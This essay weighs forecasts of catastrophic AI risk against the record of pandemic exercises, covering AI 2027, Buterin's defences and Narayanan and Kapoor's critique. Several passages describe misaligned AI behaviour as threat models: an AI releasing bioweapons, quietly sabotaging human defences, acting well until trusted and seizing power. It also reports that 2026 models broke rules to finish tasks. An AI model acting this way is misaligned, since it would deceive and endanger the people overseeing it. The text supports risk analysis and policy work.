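Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 20% chance of highly capable AI by 2050, and a 25% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a 5% chance of catastrophe. If the forecaster raises the first number to 80% because of benchmark scores, the overall chance becomes 20%. But if the second number should have been 5%, the correct overall chance is 4%, and correcting only the first number has made the forecast much worse. The original errors had nearly cancelled, as the two errors in Event 201's death toll partly did.

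The panel's figures suggest that the speed of AI progress is the smaller part of the disagreement. Learning that progress will be rapid would double the median expert's estimate for 2100, from 5% to 10%, but in 2022 AI specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of nearly six on catastrophe and eight on extinction. The tournament's organisers found that the participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. When both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, those events can't show which side is right about the end of the century.

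To test whether accuracy was linked to beliefs about risk, the institute divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. This is only limited evidence against a link, because the questions included hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so someone unusually good at judging AI might not stand out. The next large set of questions is due to be settled in 2030.

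### How far informed people still disagree

In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed several people who follow AI closely. The table shows when they think AI will overtake people, alongside the panel's views from the spring.

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center | 16 November | 1 in 3 chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year, unless development slows |
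| Dwarkesh Patel | 24 November | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 27 November | Over 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | 27 November | About 20% chance of the same; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May | Median of 2047 for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century |
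| Panel experts | April–May | Median of 2050 for the same |

The first four rows come from three pieces by Patel (2026): *Paul Christiano*, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The panel defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks of every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. Kokotajlo thinks something more powerful will probably exist more than 20 years earlier.

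People who talk to a podcaster about superintelligence are more likely than most to expect it soon, so the table doesn't show how common each view is. The panel includes staff of the leading AI companies, so the gap is not simply between insiders and outsiders.

Estimates of the danger differ at least as much. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the autumn that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10%. Harford (2026) quotes this in *The problem with P(doom)* and mocks the habit of making up such numbers. The mockery is partly fair, because no record of similar events supports 10% over 1%. But vaguer language is no better. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon, which a reader could take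 to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That preference is compatible with a wide range of estimates of the risk, because someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could reasonably want to slow down.

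The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo is unusual because it has a deadline. Kokotajlo gave AI a more than 50% chance of surpassing every human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave it about 20%. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1 (80% against less than 50%). Either result would shift the odds between them more than 50 years without a catastrophe would shift the odds between the 1% and 0.1% forecasters. Neither result would show whether such an AI would be dangerous.

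## What the pandemic record implies for AI scenarios

Nothing that happened up to December 2026 shows how likely a highly capable AI would be to cause a catastrophe, so people on every side draw on COVID-19 for evidence. Some say that governments ignored warnings about a pandemic and should not repeat the mistake with AI. Others reply that frightening scenarios leave out the ways people defend themselves, or that AI has too little in common with a virus for either lesson to apply. Nearly all argue from the pandemic itself rather than the exercises held before it, so applying their arguments to Event 201 or Crimson Contagion requires a further inference.

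### The case for acting on warnings

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the company OthersideAI, asked readers of *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. He thought AI had reached the same "this seems overblown" phase. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply with the same title, accepted that AI could now do long and complex tasks quickly, but called the rest of the essay irresponsible and unproductive.

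Kokotajlo's team makes the comparison more carefully in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which cites a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020 on two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" extrapolated the infection curve and expected a global pandemic, while "base-raters" doubted that the curve would hold because very bad outcomes are rare. Cowen noted that Tetlock's research usually favours base rates, but admitted that he was growing more concerned. The growthers were right, and the team concludes that people facing an uncertain danger should act on their best guess instead of acting as if they were sure they were safe.

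This is a good answer to anyone who treats an uncertain danger as no danger, but weaker evidence about AI. The growthers were extrapolating infections, and some share of infected people were certain to die. AI forecasters extrapolate test scores and the length of tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows what share of very capable AI systems would try to seize power. The growthers' success therefore supports forecasts of fast progress more than forecasts of catastrophe.

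COVID-19 is also only one of many alarms, and some of the others were false. The AI Futures Project anticipates this objection and mentions the unfounded panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. A closer example is the swine flu scare of 1976, when the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived. It stopped after some of them developed a rare form of paralysis.

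Acting on alarms can make sense even if most are false. Suppose one alarm in 20 is real, and precautions cost $1 billion each time and save $100 billion when the danger is real. Responding to all 20 costs $20 billion and saves $100 billion. If the precautions cost $10 billion each time, the same policy costs $200 billion, twice what it saves. The case for acting on warnings is therefore strongest for cheap precautions, such as the narrow tasks that officials completed after the South Korean drill and Cygnus.

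Some modest precautions for AI already have support from people who disagree about how quickly it will change society. In November 2025 three members of Kokotajlo's team wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with their best-known critics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did. Both sides wanted independent audits of AI systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

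The record of the exercises gives fairly strong support for taking such steps now, because they are useful across a wide range of views about the danger. It gives much less support to costly measures whose value depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

### The defences that scenarios leave out

Event 201's scriptwriters assumed that people would not change their habits, which raised the exercise's simulated death toll. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, found a similar gap in *AI 2027*. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, cures for cancer and even aging exist by 2029.

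His main target is the ending in which nearly everyone dies. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Buterin lists defences that engineers and scientists are already developing and guesses how far each would cut the spread of an airborne disease. The last column extends those guesses to a world in which each defence covers only half of the contacts through which the disease spreads:

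| Defence | Buterin's guess | With half coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered air, ventilation and ultraviolet light | 4-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Tests that alert infected people within hours | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Treatments that strengthen the immune system in the airways | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All three together | 18-fold | 2.9-fold |

An 18-fold cut would reduce the reproduction number of the original COVID-19 strain from 2.5 to about 0.14, so an outbreak would die out almost at once. Even measles, with a reproduction number of 12 to 18, would barely spread. Much depends, however, on how many buildings get the filters. If half did, the original strain would still die out, with a reproduction number of 0.87, but Delta would keep spreading, because its reproduction number would fall only from 5 to about 1.7.

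Buterin also wants laboratories to look constantly for unfamiliar viruses. Ordinary PCR tests can't do this, but newer methods read whatever genetic material is in a sample. Buterin thinks that using them widely would make a silent attack very hard.

He doesn't expect people to win such a war easily, but he hopes that a good chance of failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Even this would work only if the AI didn't control all the world's police and armed forces, couldn't hack every country's defences at once, and couldn't persuade everyone that defences are unnecessary.

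Kokotajlo (2025) thinks these conditions would fail. By that stage of the story, the misaligned AIs and their offshoots are doing nearly all the research. He argues in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that they would fund many impressive defensive projects but leave out, or do badly, the few that could stop them. He concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story, which his team kept simple partly to save words. He also challenges Buterin to write an alternative scenario up to about 2035 and predicts that Buterin will struggle to explain who builds the defences and when.

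In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeover risk, suggested that staff ask an AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. It would be suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent idea. Kokotajlo replied that the staff would probably never agree on whether an omission was sinister. His example was OpenAI, which could be doing more to limit its own power, although most people don't see this as proof of bad intentions.

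The pandemic supports Buterin's criticism of the story better than his hopes for the defences. People adapted to COVID-19 on a large scale, but only after the virus arrived. Before it arrived, governments mostly failed to build the defences they needed, such as mask supplies and extra capacity in social care, even when exercises had revealed the gap. Buterin's filters and sequencing machines would have to be in place before an attack that kills most people within hours. This distinction is an inference from the exercises, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the related point in the same discussion that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences.

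Buterin replies that AI would speed up construction. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters. This argument is convincing only if the second-strongest AI is on humanity's side.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on more ordinary defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, people would switch it off long before they let it run a factory. They also think the main defences against misuse should be outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud, but email filters and browser warnings can protect the recipient. Similarly, companies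 that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI designed them.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious organisations, and that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval.

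Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that they don't expect society to adapt automatically. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI was a normal technology. He accepted their view of its effect on jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They still prefer strengthening those defences to restricting AI models, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. But they admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. GAO's auditors found much the same when they compared a decade of biological exercises.

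In a joint essay, the two camps agree that it would count against the calmer view if, within a decade, companies developed and deployed AI that could learn, adapt and work alone at least as well as top human experts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That already looks too cautious, since AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow ten months after the essay was published. However, mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so the solution is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, that slow feedback from the real world will limit AI.

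### How an AI differs from a virus

Some of Shumer's critics reject the comparison with COVID-19 altogether. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, writes that the virus was "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation and purchasing departments. The technology presenter John Coogan also rejects the comparison in *AI Is Not Covid*. According to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), a summary of the discussion on his programme, AI will affect one industry after another, while COVID-19 threatened everybody at once. These are good objections to a forecast of sudden mass unemployment. They matter less for a catastrophe such as an AI attack on a power grid, which wouldn't require the grid's operator to have bought the AI.

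A more serious difference is that pandemics have a historical frequency. If the yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 were above about 3%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of going the 101 years before 2020 without one. By the same standard, the four years without an AI takeover since ChatGPT appeared rule out only yearly chances above about 53%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that numerical estimates of AI risk have no real foundation. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could resolve the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled it. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, but the AI Futures Project answers that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear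 war too, with two skilled groups differing tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

Estimates of pandemic risk disagree too, even though they can draw on a history of pandemics. The estimated yearly chance of a toll like COVID-19's rose from 0.2% to 2.9% between two versions of one model. So the two subjects differ only in degree, though the difference is large. The lack of a history doesn't move an estimate of AI catastrophe up or down, but it clearly should make the range around it much wider. For the same reason, nobody should apply the 2–3% yearly chance of a severe pandemic to AI.

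A virus also can't plan. SARS-CoV-2 evolved variants that escaped immunity, but only through random mutation and natural selection. An AI with hostile goals could look for defences that people had neglected, or behave well until they trusted it. The AI Futures Project borrows a joke from computer security that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but nothing protects them from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency.

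This difference raises the estimate sharply for a highly capable AI with hostile long-term goals, because the adaptation that limited COVID-19 would be a poor guide to what people could achieve against an opponent that also adapts. It raises the overall estimate less, since the misbehaving models of 2026 broke rules to finish their tasks and showed no such goals. Planning also makes an AI easier to deter than a virus, as Buterin hopes. Engineers can test an AI and study its internal workings before they release it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a major advantage for the defenders.

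In an AI scenario, governments could have more or less time to react than in 2020, when most had a few weeks between the first reports from Wuhan and their own first large outbreak. Buterin said in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that if all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio of the leader's ability to the others' stays the same, but if growth itself speeds up, the leader pulls away. For example, a leader six months ahead of a rival is twice as capable when ability doubles every six months, but 2⁶, or 64, times as capable when it doubles every month.

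Kokotajlo thinks that defenders six months behind would probably lose. Davidson thinks they could cope, because even a very capable AI would need years to build the physical equipment for a takeover. There is too little evidence to choose between them, so the uncertainty about timing is no reason to raise or lower the estimate. That uncertainty does make hidden progress especially dangerous. American officials lost weeks in February 2020 because faulty tests concealed how far the virus had spread, and a company that improved its AI in secret could leave the public equally ignorant. Both sides in the Asterisk essay want governments to watch for such hidden progress.

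The most important difference between pandemics and AI may be how society responds. Frightened people stayed at home in 2020, which slowed the virus. Fear of a rival's AI can lead a company or government to work faster and skip safety tests, which increases the danger. Some countries also competed harmfully in the pandemic by keeping masks for themselves, but people who avoided infection usually protected others too.

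Narayanan and Kapoor think such races are an old problem that governments know how to handle. American steamboat, meatpacking and aviation companies neglected safety until regulation made them bear the consequences. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe reactors, because a reactor accident mainly harms the country where it happens.

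These examples are reassuring about commercial AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and the catastrophe in *AI 2027* depends on two governments handing their armed forces to AI. They also accept that regulators acted slowly on social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product. Kokotajlo expects making an advanced AI safe would set a company back by more than three months. At the end of 2025 the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, so a delay that long would have put it behind.

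Governments might cooperate instead. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, although the team calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction". Competition therefore raises the estimate, moderately for military AI and only slightly for commercial AI, and a treaty could reverse the effect. Competition also prevents us from applying a pandemic script's correction to AI scenarios. Event 201's death toll was about four times too high, but it would be a mistake to divide the danger in *AI 2027* by four for that reason.

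### Selection and funding

Event 201 became famous because people singled it out in hindsight, and the same could happen to an AI scenario. If an AI disaster happens, journalists will probably find a scenario that resembles it and forget the others.

Funding may bias the sample of scenarios before any disaster happens. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, paid for both Clade X and Event 201 and has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. A funder that already worries about rare disasters will tend to choose applicants who share that worry, and a researcher who concludes that the danger is small has less reason to apply for another grant. The published scenarios could then be more alarming than most experts' views even if every writer was honest. The death tolls fit this suspicion, since they were far too high in the two exercises that Open Philanthropy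 funded and too low in the American government's Crimson Contagion. Shared funding also means that when specialists in pandemics and in AI both say the world neglects catastrophes, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

In the funder's defence, it may have chosen these subjects because the evidence was good. It was paying for pandemic exercises before 2020, and a severe pandemic followed. Governments that ran exercises with their own money found many of the same weaknesses. Two exercises are too few to establish a pattern, and their organisers had another reason to set high death tolls, which was to give the players hard decisions. Critics of the scenarios also have commitments. Buterin founded Balvi, a fund that supports defences against pandemics, and he thanks its volunteers for reviewing his essay.

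The possible bias is a moderately good reason to ignore the number of AI catastrophe scenarios, and anyone who has treated that number as evidence has reason to lower their estimate a little. It isn't a reason to reject any particular claim, because funding a dated prediction doesn't make it come true.

### Rewriting a claim so that it can be scored

In the mid-2030 attack in *AI 2027*, the biological weapons "silently infect almost everyone". Nobody would want to wait for the outcome to score that claim. But it contains a smaller one, that health agencies would not notice a new organism spreading through major cities, and officials could test this safely before 2030. A scorable version might look like this:

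| Part | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Date | The test ends on 30 June 2029, about a year before the attack in the story |
| Measurable condition | GAO secretly adds a harmless, previously unseen genetic sequence to routine wastewater samples from ten American cities, doubling the amount every four days. The claim is true if laboratories for fewer than five cities report it within 28 days |
| Probability if society does not respond | 90%, if Congress has not funded continuous sequencing in all ten cities by the end of 2027 |
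| Probability if society responds | 30%, if Congress has funded it |
| Owner of the remedy | CDC's wastewater monitoring programme |

The percentages are illustrations, and Buterin and Kokotajlo could each supply their own. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely the response is. With a 30% chance that Congress provides the money, the overall probability that the sequence goes largely unnoticed is:

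(0.7 × 90%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 72%

Separating the branches stops a forecaster from making excuses for a wrong forecast. If Congress pays for the sequencing and the laboratories find the sequence, the warning may have helped. The 90% forecast was not wrong, because its condition never arose, and only the 30% forecast is scored. In *AI 2027* itself, the prediction would appear to have failed if the defenders succeeded.

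The remedy has one owner because exercises with no clear owner, such as Alice, achieved little. CDC already collects wastewater samples across the country, mostly to look for known viruses, so it could do most of the work without persuading another department. Congress could fund the work through a multi-year contract, which would make it harder to move the staff to the next emergency. GAO should run the test because CDC would have a reason to make its own test easy.

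The result would not show whether an AI would ever attempt such an attack. Kokotajlo could also object that a hostile AI might have sabotaged the laboratories' software by then. That objection needs a separate claim. Davidson's check could supply one if it came with a stated probability that an AI's 50 best defences will omit at least one of the human experts' top ten.

GAO could repeat the wastewater test every three months, which would produce 200 results from individual cities after five years. Results from cities that shared a laboratory or a method would tend to be correlated, so the full set would be equivalent to fewer than 200 independent cases. It would probably still be large enough to tell whether a forecaster who said 30% should have said 60%.
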